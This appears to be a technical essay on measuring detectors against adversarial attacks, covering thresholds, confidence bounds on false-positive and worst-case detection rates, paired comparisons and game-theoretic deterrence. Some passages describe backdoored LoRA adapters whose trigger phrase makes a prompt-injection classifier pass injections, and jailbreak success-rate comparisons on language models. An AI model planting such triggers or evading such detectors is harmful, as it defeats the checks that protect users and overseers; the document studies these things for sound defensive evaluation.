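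The rule for setting the threshold has to be the same for every detector in a comparison. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) sets CUSUM and a stateless test to the same false-alarm rate before comparing the damage that undetected attacks can do. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) does the same for several detectors on a power grid, then solves the same attack problem against each. It also notes that if the threshold is based on average behaviour, one controller's normal readings may already exceed it. The attack problem, which doesn't allow alarms, then has no solution because that controller would raise one even without an attack. An evaluator who saw only "no attack found" could mistake a badly set threshold for a strong detector.

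The same study uses a threshold that widens during a grid disturbance and tightens afterwards. This avoids false alarms, but an attacker could wait for a disturbance and attack while the threshold is wider. If the threshold moves, a report should include attacks timed for when it is widest.

The two figures may also need different sources of data. Urbina and colleagues consider records from real plants best for false alarms and simulations best for attacks, since it is unsafe to run attacks such as flooding on a working plant. Anyone who combines the two sources should state this in the report, because a detector may raise more false alarms in a real plant than in the simulation used to test attacks.

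For a malware detector, the main result might read: "We set the threshold on 20,000 benign apps from January and measured an FPR of 0.9% on another 20,000 from February. We then attacked 1,000 malicious apps with two searches, each limited to 50 feature changes and 10,000 queries per app. For 34% of the apps, the detector caught every version the searches produced." The report would also give an error range for both rates and a table of results for each combination of several budgets and FPRs.

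## Statistical error in a measured minimum

A measured minimum detection probability is too high if the search misses the least detectable attack. It tends to be too low when testers try many attacks on a limited number of inputs and report the lowest result, because that result is usually low partly by chance.

**measured minimum − true minimum = search error + sampling error**

The search error is the gap between the true minimum and the lowest true detection rate among the attacks testers tried, so it can't be negative. The sampling error is zero or negative on average. The two may cancel, but nobody can tell from the result whether they have. An attack's true detection rate is always an upper bound on the true minimum, but sampling error can push its measured rate below that minimum.

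### The lowest of 20 results

Suppose a detector catches each of 20 attacks 80% of the time, and testers try each attack on its own sample of 100 inputs. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. On average, the lowest of 20 independent, normally distributed results is 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The lowest measured rate therefore averages about 72.5%, although the true minimum is 80%.

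| Attacks tried, all with a true rate of 80% | 100 inputs each | 1,000 inputs each | 10,000 inputs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.3% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| 20 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 76.8% | 79.0% |

Testers who try more attacks on small samples make a detector look worse, even if the extra attacks are no better than the first few. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that it is strongest when there are many close competitors. If the detector caught one of the 20 attacks only 60% of the time, that attack would nearly always have the lowest measured rate, and the bias would almost disappear.

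The bias also has an upper limit, whatever the shape of the noise. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved that for independent noise, the bias in the highest of M scores is at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V, where V is the sum of the scores' variances. The same limit applies to the size of the bias in the lowest score, because reversing the signs turns the lowest score into the highest. For the 20 attacks, the limit is 12.3 points.

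The bias also appears in real test results for eight configurations of a language model, with a budget of 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Giving each configuration its own eight questions overstated the best score by 18.9 points on average. Giving all eight configurations the same 64 questions overstated it by 3.1 points. Part of the improvement comes from having more questions per configuration. The rest comes from using the same questions for all of them, because a hard set lowers all the scores together and has less effect on which is highest. For the same reason, testers should run all their attacks on the same inputs.

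The per-input worst case mostly avoids this bias if the detector is deterministic. Each version of an input either raises an alarm or doesn't, so for a fixed list of attacks the average over inputs is an unbiased estimate. Goodfellow (2018) recommends this figure in *New CleverHans Feature* under the name "attack bundling". With a randomised detector, trying 20 versions of each input once measures how often the detector catches all 20 attempts, rather than how often it catches the least detectable version. If it catches each version independently 80% of the time, it catches all 20 on only about 1% of inputs.

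### Measuring the chosen attack again

The usual remedy is to choose the attack on one sample of inputs, measure it again on another, and report only the second result. In the example, the chosen attack's detection rate averages 72.5% on the first sample and 80% on the second, because random error in the second sample didn't affect which attack was chosen.

The second measurement can be too high if testers chose the wrong attack. Suppose the detector catches one attack 70% of the time and another 80%. With 100 inputs per attack, testers choose the wrong one about 5% of the time, and the second measurement averages 70.5%. With 25 inputs per attack, they choose the wrong one about 21% of the time, and the average rises to about 72%. This error is easier to accept than the first because the second measurement is still an unbiased estimate of the detection rate for a real attack, and that rate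 is an upper bound on the worst case.

Splitting the data also makes the estimate less precise. With 200 inputs in total, using only half for the second measurement raises the standard error from 2.8 to 4 percentage points. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that when one candidate was clearly ahead, the uncorrected figure was often more accurate than a corrected one.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by splitting the data many times and averaging the results. The method would need changes to measure a worst case, because it takes a weighted average of the candidates instead of choosing one. With the paper's main setting, it would give an attack with 70% detection only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 80%, so the result would be close to an average over attacks.

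A second measurement doesn't correct for a search that missed a stronger attack. If the detector catches some untried attack only 40% of the time, a second sample of the chosen attack will still give about 80%. The second sample also doesn't help if it comes from the same unrepresentative source as the first. If testers dislike the second result and go back to choose another attack, they need a third sample.

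Many attacks are search procedures that produce a different change for each input. For these attacks, testers choose the procedure and its settings on the first sample, then rerun the whole search from scratch on the second.

### Confidence bounds on each rate

The second measurement still has sampling error. The Clopper–Pearson method turns a count into a confidence interval without assuming a normal distribution. If a detector catches k of n attacks, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the true detection rate at which the probability of k or fewer catches is 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of k or more catches is 2.5%. For 80 catches in 100 attacks, the interval runs from 70.8% to 87.3%.

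Only the upper limit applies to the worst case, because another attack may be harder to detect.

For the false-positive rate (FPR), operators mostly need an upper limit. If a detector raises no alarms on n independent benign inputs, the 95% upper limit is the rate p at which such a clean result would have a probability of 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

A clean result on 300 inputs therefore supports an FPR of at most 1%, and supporting 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs. Any false alarms raise the requirement:

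| False alarms observed | Benign inputs needed to support an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A small test with no false alarms hardly distinguishes between low false-positive rates. Kaur (2026) makes the same point about tests for harmful model responses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the arithmetic is the same. A test of 520 inputs has a 77% chance of producing no false alarms if the true rate is 0.05% and a 59% chance if it is 0.1%. The test would need about 4,600 inputs for that result to be ten times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

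The same rule applies to failed attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no successes in 300 attempts on their layered filters with Llama-2, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate of those searches was 1%, if the attempts were independent. Kaur shows that a failed search is strong evidence that a system is strong only if the search would have succeeded much more often against a weak one. If the search would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If it would break 85% of strong ones instead, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

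### A threshold set on four clean adapters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that a false-positive rate of zero can mean little. The paper studies adapters, small files that customise a language model for a particular task and that people share on public sites. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, and poisoned the training data of some so that a trigger phrase would make the adapter label an injection as benign.

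Lelle's detector puts 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often each phrase makes the adapter label them benign. One of its scores is the gap between the highest of these rates and their average. Lelle tested the detector on 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. With the threshold at the highest clean score, 0.025, it caught all the poisoned adapters. When Lelle removed every phrase that resembled the trigger and recalibrated, it caught 25.

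The FPR on the four clean adapters is zero by construction, because Lelle set the threshold at their highest score. If they are a random sample of clean adapters, the chance that none of them falls in the top-scoring fraction p of all clean adapters is (1 − p)⁴. This is 5% when p is 53%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the true FPR is 53%. If the threshold were set this way on many samples of four, the true FPR would average 20%.

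Lelle rightly calls the claim a strong statement about "these specific 4 adapters", not about clean adapters in general, and expects the threshold to rise with more of them. Another of Lelle's experiments supports this caution, because one clean adapter scored 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025. That experiment used a larger set of 45 phrases, which makes a high maximum more likely, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But Lelle used the same threshold to interpret the results.

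A larger sample would help only if it resembled the adapters that people download. Lelle also tested a detector that examines an adapter's weights. With a threshold set on adapters of one size, it flagged all three clean adapters of a larger size.

The detection rates are uncertain too. Catching 30 of 30 gives a 95% lower limit of about 90%, and catching 25 of 30 gives an interval from 65% to 94%. These limits apply only to static attacks, since nobody designed the backdoors to evade this detector.

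### How threshold error affects detection

The same problem is milder with larger calibration samples. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and set each threshold so that the measured FPR was at most 5%. The true FPR was above 5% for about half of them.

They correct this by choosing a slightly higher threshold. If m of n calibration scores lie above the threshold, then for continuous scores:

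**P(true FPR > α) = P(at most m of n benign inputs score in the top fraction α)**

When a threshold is set using 1,000 benign inputs and a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, leaving ten scores above the threshold gives a 58% chance that the true FPR is over 1%. Leaving four reduces the chance to 3%. With fewer than 299 benign inputs, the chance is more than 5% even if the threshold is set at the highest benign score.

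Error in the threshold carries over into the detection rate. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that the true FPR of a threshold set by rank follows a beta distribution. With ten of 1,000 benign scores above the threshold, 90% of calibration samples give a true FPR between 0.6% and 1.7%. In the earlier Gaussian example, with attacks two standard deviations above benign use, detection is 37% at an FPR of exactly 1%, but ranges from 31% to 45% across those FPRs. Testing more attacks can't narrow that range, because it comes entirely from the benign sample.

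Evaluators can avoid the problem by making their claim about one frozen threshold rather than about an FPR of exactly 1%. They measure the FPR on new benign inputs and detection on attacks, then calculate a 97.5% confidence limit for each. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence.

The malware detector DeepTrust flagged 49 of 5,000 benign apps and caught 19.9% of 1,250 malicious apps after 100 changes. If the apps are independent samples, we can be 95% confident that its FPR is at most 1.3% and its worst-case detection at most about 22%. DeepTrust met the competition's 1% FPR limit on the test apps, but its true FPR could be higher.

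Tong and colleagues extend joint bounds to a whole curve with their "NP-ROC band", which gives a range for the detection rate at each guaranteed FPR. The guarantee covers one point at a time, so evaluators who choose the most attractive point after seeing the band need a wider band.

### Bounds for many attacks

Evaluators who don't re-measure on new inputs can instead correct for the number of attacks. They may not need this correction, depending on which confidence limit they want.

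An upper limit on the worst case needs a correction for the number of attacks tested. Suppose a detector's true catch rate is 80% against each of 20 attacks, and each attack is tested on 100 inputs. If the lowest result is 72 catches, the ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit for that attack is 79%, which is below the true rate. With 20 independent results, at least one upper limit will be too low about half the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by 20, so each limit has at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong. This raises the upper limit for 72 catches to about 84%.

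To set a lower limit on the minimum detection probability across the listed attacks, evaluators can calculate an ordinary 95% lower limit for each attack and report the lowest. They do not need to correct for the number of attacks, because the reported limit can be too high only if the limit for the truly least detectable attack is too high, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The reported limit covers only the attacks on the list.

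Bonferroni limits are valid even if the results are correlated, but they can then be wider than necessary. Zhang and colleagues instead use a bootstrap, a simulation that repeatedly reweights the test inputs at random. They apply the same weights to every system and search budget, which preserves the correlations between results. An evaluation with four budgets and three FPRs could use a similar method to get limits that hold for all 12 results at once.

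### Inputs from the same source

All these calculations assume independent inputs. Messages from the same user, alarms in the same session and rewordings of the same request tend to give similar results, so they contain less information than the same number of independent inputs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error of scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for questions that share a passage. With the larger error, the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

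Similarity between messages from the same user can have a larger effect on a false-positive rate. Suppose 100 users send 30 messages each, and a detector raises no alarms. Treating the 3,000 messages as independent gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the false-positive rate. But if each user's messages are nearly alike, the sample is closer to 100 independent observations, which would give a limit of 3%. Without any false alarms, we can't estimate how strongly they cluster by user, so it is safer to count users than messages.

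Attack data often have a structure like 50 harmful requests with 20 wordings each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles similar data by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. A tester would draw 50 requests at random, with repeats allowed, keep every wording of each and recalculate the detection rate. The standard deviation of the rate over many such draws estimates the standard error. A tester who splits the data to re-measure an attack also has to keep all wordings of a request on the same side of the split.

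Lelle's 30 poisoned adapters form groups too, since they come from ten levels of poisoning and three random seeds. The detector missed four of the ten adapters with one seed and one of the other 20. With only three seeds, the 65% to 94% interval is probably too narrow.

### Comparing two detectors

Evaluators should compare two detectors on the same inputs and analyse the difference on each input. Suppose detector A catches 800 of 1,000 attacks and detector B catches 770. If each detector were tested on its own random sample, the three-point difference would have a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be chance. Suppose instead that both were tested on the same attacks, and A alone caught 50 while B alone caught 20. Their results match on the other 930, so those attacks add no noise. The standard error falls to 0.8 points, which makes the difference hard to attribute to chance.

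Miller recommends paired comparisons because the same items tend to be hard even for unrelated systems. If a detector or attack is random, averaging several runs per input reduces the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on 164 coding problems at 4 points with one answer per problem, and at 1 to 2 points when several answers per problem are averaged.

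For static attacks, both detectors should receive the same altered inputs. For adaptive attacks, evaluators should start from the same original inputs and run the same search, with the same budget, separately against each detector. Reusing attacks optimised against one detector to test the other would give the second an unfair advantage.

Attacks being compared also need the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack on a language model succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack had up to 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. In the paper's own test on Llama 2, repeating each unmodified request 50 times produced at least one success for 83% of requests.

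Pairing doesn't correct errors in deciding whether an attack worked. Evaluators often leave this decision to another model, the judge, which may make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and reports more false ones on the second. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

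## Whether the worst case is the right figure to report

An operator who faces thousands of crude attacks a week may care more about how many the detector will catch than about the one attack it is least likely to catch. The worst case is still worth reporting, mainly because attackers choose their attacks, so a high average detection rate lasts only until they find an attack that the detector usually misses. Records of past attacks also leave out those that nobody noticed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concludes that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Its new attacks got past seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018.

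An evaluator who reports a worst-case figure also doesn't have to guess what attackers want. In his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time*, by Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), Akira Okada notes that when an inspector and a violator have exactly opposite aims, their best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To study whether inspection deters violations, analysts also need to know what each side stands to gain and lose.

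### Attackers who use cheap methods

Many worst-case evaluations use gradients to search for attacks, but critics doubt that criminals do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have not prioritised defences against algorithmic attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also studied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's detector was uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small subset of the rest used tricks that have been around for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their own expertise and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

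The phishing sample came from pages the detector marked "uncertain", so it can't rule out more sophisticated attacks. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was benign, and the page would not be in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection. Outsiders can't normally see a deployed model's gradients or query it, and network features constrain one another. The paper describes blind changes, which require no access to the model or knowledge of it, as the most practical attacks.

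But gradients are only the evaluator's search tool. Blind changes also lower a detector's worst-case detection probability if they get past it and fall within the admissible set. The objection matters when a detector catches the easy attacks and misses only those that take a lot of knowledge or effort. Evaluators can then report a second minimum over attacks that need no inside knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers without such knowledge, because these attackers are more common. They also want measures of an attack's effort to include people's time as well as queries and computing.

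Attacks that take little effort can still target a detector's weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) used 451,000 real phishing sites to test detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. Some sites that evaded them had no logo, or had one in a different colour. Others lacked the login form that a detector looked for, or had logos that the detector confused with harmless ones. Ji and colleagues describe these as ways attackers bypass detectors, but they ran the detectors on sites that had already been built, and some of the sites' creators may never have had these detectors in mind.

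In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues give more direct evidence of evasion in practice. They studied ten months of phishing messages that passed every security layer at five companies and that users then reported. They conclude that sophisticated evasion is becoming more common. Their sample contains only messages that got through, so it can't show what share of all phishing gets through.

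### Budgets that don't match real constraints

A worst-case figure can also be too optimistic. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers will put up with heavy cropping, an added background or a recording of a television screen. Pirates already make these changes, which a tight limit on changes to pixel values would rule out. A detector could therefore have a high worst-case detection probability within that limit and still miss most pirated streams.

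Gilmer and colleagues propose describing attackers by what they can submit. A video pirate, for example, can change the video in any way that preserves its content. Someone who wants a voice assistant to unlock a door may be able to play any sound that doesn't make a listener suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues think researchers who study a set of rules for attackers for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real situation where those rules apply. They exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism.

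The remedy is to change the set of allowed attacks and still report the minimum, because an average over small pixel changes would also miss cropping. But a realistic set is usually harder to search, so the measured minimum may be further above the true one. For the boxing match, evaluators could start with the tricks pirates already use and have people try to improve on them.

### Designing for the worst case

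Another objection is that preparing for the strongest attacker makes a defence worse against ordinary ones. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) tested this in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, using a simulated network of 50 computers in which a ransomware attacker tries to take over more than 80% of the machines while an automated defender repairs and protects them. They trained a "pessimistic" defender against an attacker with as much information as the defender, and an "optimistic" one against an attacker who could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours.

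The pessimistic defender scored worse on average over 500 test games per setting. It spent 42% of its moves on restoring machines, the action with the largest score penalty, compared with 33% for the optimistic defender. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating what attackers know leads a defender to overreact to false alarms.

Poor training explains part of the difference. The pessimistic defender learned to limit its losses instead of trying to remove the attacker, and it performed worse with longer training. A defender with the best possible worst case would do at least as well as any other when each faced its own toughest attacker. Galinkin and colleagues didn't search for the toughest attacker against each trained defender, so their experiment can't show what an optimal worst-case defender would lose against ordinary attackers.

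Even so, a choice based only on the worst case can be a bad one. Suppose an operator has to choose between two detectors with the same false-positive rate:

| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Least detectable attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 30% |

B has the better worst case, but A catches far more ordinary attacks. Reporting the worst case doesn't oblige the operator to choose B.

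### Expected loss and regret

If the operator knows how common each kind of attacker is, they can choose the detector with the lowest expected loss. When all attacks do the same damage, A is better unless more than 71% of attackers use the least detectable attack. But suppose 5% of attackers use it, and each success does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary attack. Then B is better, with an expected loss of about 379 units per 100 attacks, compared with about 405 for A.

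This method requires estimates of the mix of attackers and the damage they do. It also assumes that the mix stays the same after the operator chooses a detector. If the operator installs detector A and 95% of ordinary attacks fail, attackers have a strong reason to try a different attack. An estimate from last year's attacks is therefore most reliable when attackers can't easily learn or change their methods.

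An operator can compare detectors by regret without estimating how common each attacker is. Regret is how far a detector falls short of the best one available for a given kind of attack. Detector A falls 10 points short on the least detectable attack, and B falls 25 points short on ordinary attacks. The operator chooses A because its largest shortfall is smaller. Granese and colleagues used a rule of this kind to combine their four image detectors.

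The result depends on which detectors are on the list. Suppose a third detector, C, catches 60% of ordinary attacks and 50% of the least detectable. A now falls up to 30 points short of the best detector for an attack, B 25 and C 35, so adding C switches the choice from A to B even though C isn't chosen. Regret also gives a ten-point shortfall the same weight for every attack unless the operator converts it into damage.

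An evaluator could mix these approaches by taking a weighted average of expected and worst-case detection, but would have to justify the weight. Similarly, the attackers in some of Galinkin's simulations combined best-case and worst-case plans with a prior guess about what to do, and relied less on the guess as they saw more of the defender's responses.

### Attackers with something to gain

Equilibrium analysis replaces a fixed mix of attackers with an attacker who weighs rewards against the risk of being caught. The defender chooses a detection rule and the attacker chooses an attack. At equilibrium, neither could do better by changing only their own choice. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) use this approach in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* because they consider worst-case assumptions too pessimistic when the attacker's aims aren't the exact opposite of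 the defender's.

Suppose 10 of every 100 app developers are scammers. A mild scam earns 2 units and an aggressive one earns 5, even if the app store later catches the scammer. When it does, the scammer loses 10 units and the store gains 10. Of the honest apps, 90% look like the mild scam and 10% look like the aggressive one. The store loses 5 units for each false alarm.

In equilibrium, the store flags 30% of apps that look aggressive and none that look mild. An aggressive scam then earns 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2 on average, the same as a mild one. Scammers choose the aggressive version 45% of the time, which makes 4.5 aggressive scammers among 100 developers. Nine honest apps look like theirs. The store would gain 45 units by catching the scammers and lose 45 by flagging the honest apps, so it has no reason to flag more or fewer of the apps that look aggressive.

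The store's false-positive rate is 3%. Its worst-case detection probability over both scams is zero, because it has decided that catching mild scams isn't worth the false alarms. If the harm floor excludes mild scams, the worst case is 30%. An evaluator can therefore use an equilibrium to help decide where to put the harm floor.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward, usually choosing the threshold at random. Their game has the same best strategies as a zero-sum game, so solving it still involves worst-case reasoning, but about payoffs instead of detection probabilities.

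The result depends on knowing those payoffs. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that both sides know them, there is only one type of strategic attacker, and the penalty for being caught is the same for every attack. They also assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This may be reasonable for malicious apps or fake news, which can earn money before anyone removes them, but not for spam that a filter blocks before delivery.

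Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, apply the same idea to the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Their attacker alters messages before they reach the detector and incurs a penalty that rises with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original distributions. The parameter λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the benefit of avoiding detection.

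They first consider a "passive" detector, which uses the ordinary Neyman–Pearson rule and doesn't expect anyone to alter messages. The attacker leaves benign messages alone, so the false-positive rate stays the same. For malicious messages, their solution implies:

**odds of detection after alteration = e^(−1/λ) × odds of detection before**

The earlier Gaussian detector catches 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection falls only to 71% with λ = 5, but to 52% with λ = 1 and 2% with λ = 0.2. Plotting such results for every false-positive rate gives an equilibrium ROC curve, which accounts for the attacker's response.

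A "proactive" detector expects alterations and changes its rule to allow for them. Hu and colleagues find that it does better than the passive detector but worse than an ordinary detector with no attacker. The proactive detector limits the probability that a flagged message is benign rather than the false-positive rate. With one attack per 1,000 messages and a limit of 1%, it flags only messages that are at least about 99,000 times as likely under attack as under benign use.

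The penalty λ for altering messages replaces a limit on how much the attacker can change them. If λ is zero, the attacker can evade the passive detector completely. An evaluator who doesn't know how large a change an attacker can make will probably find λ no easier to estimate, but varying λ shows how much the result depends on the guess.

### How much detection deters an attacker

Payoffs are unavoidable when the aim is to discourage attacks. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers a state that has signed an arms-control treaty and may cheat. It loses b if inspectors catch it and gains d if they don't. If it complies, a false alarm costs it f. With a false-positive rate of α and a miss probability of β, complying is worth −fα on average and cheating is worth −b(1 − β) + dβ. The state does better by complying when:

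**β < (b − fα) / (b + d)**

The detection probability, 1 − β, must therefore be above (d + fα)/(b + d). For two attackers and a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives:

| Attacker | Penalty b | Gain d | False-alarm cost f | Detection needed | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 10 | 20.1% | 21% |
| Second | 11 | 89 | 10 | 89.1% | 90% |

Attacking is worth −1 on average to each attacker and complying is worth −0.1, so a 21% detection probability deters the first attacker exactly as strongly as 90% deters the second. If the second attacker's detection probability fell to 85%, attacking would be worth +4 on average to that attacker.

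False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish people who comply. At a false-positive rate of 20%, deterring the first attacker takes a detection probability above 22%, so 21% is no longer enough. But lowering the threshold raises detection as well as false alarms, so the operator can look for the lowest false-positive rate that deters. For the Gaussian detector with attacks two standard deviations above benign use, that rate is about 0.22% against the first attacker and 27% against the second, which few operators could tolerate.

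The miss probability in this condition has to be the one the attacker can achieve. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), as described in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), splits the problem in two. It first finds the test that minimises the worst-case miss probability at each false-positive rate, then uses that probability to work out whether cheating is worthwhile. If some violations bring a larger gain than others, evaluators need to check the condition for each one, since a more lucrative attack may be worth trying even if it is easier to detect.

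No level of detection deters an attacker who loses nothing when caught. A spammer who can open a new account after every block faces almost no penalty, so the filter can stop messages but can't make spamming unprofitable. Raising the cost of each attempt may help more, because it reduces the net gain d.

Deterrence also depends on whether the inspector keeps inspecting. If the state always complies, inspections produce only false alarms, and the inspector is better off stopping. The state can then cheat safely. When the inspector is free to stop, Avenhaus finds an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. If the detection rate is 21%, the false-positive rate is 1%, and each detection benefits the inspector ten times as much as a false alarm harms it, the state cheats about 0.5% of the time. If the inspector can credibly commit to inspecting every time at a suitable false-positive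 rate, the state always complies. An automatic detector makes this commitment easier, provided the operator doesn't switch it off when false alarms become a nuisance.

Real behaviour can differ from the equilibrium. Avenhaus also modelled ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In his model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspectors if passengers play their equilibrium strategy. In practice, inspections were about as frequent as the model recommends, but fines covered only about half the cost. One reason he gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognised inspectors in time to avoid them.

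### Printing an average beside the worst case

An average over current attacks helps an operator estimate how many attacks will get through next month and how much work they will cause. It also helps in choosing between detectors with similar worst cases, including detectors that all do little better than a random alarm against the least detectable attack. Evaluators should report it whenever they have recent attacks from the setting where the detector will run. The worst case is the right figure for making a promise about detection, or for deciding whether an informed attacker would find an attack worthwhile.

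The attacks in the average need to be representative. Ji and colleagues found that several phishing detectors did much worse on real sites than on the curated collections originally used to evaluate them. The average also needs to be reported with a false-positive rate. One detector, PhishZoo, caught 78% of the phishing sites but flagged 93% of the benign ones, so flagging 93% of all sites at random would have caught more phishing sites.

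The report should state where and when the attacks in the average were recorded. For detector A, it could read: "At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95% of the attacks recorded on this network between January and June, and 20% of attacks when the attacker chose the least detectable method we found." If evaluators have no evidence of how common each attack is, they can list a detection rate for each one instead of an average.
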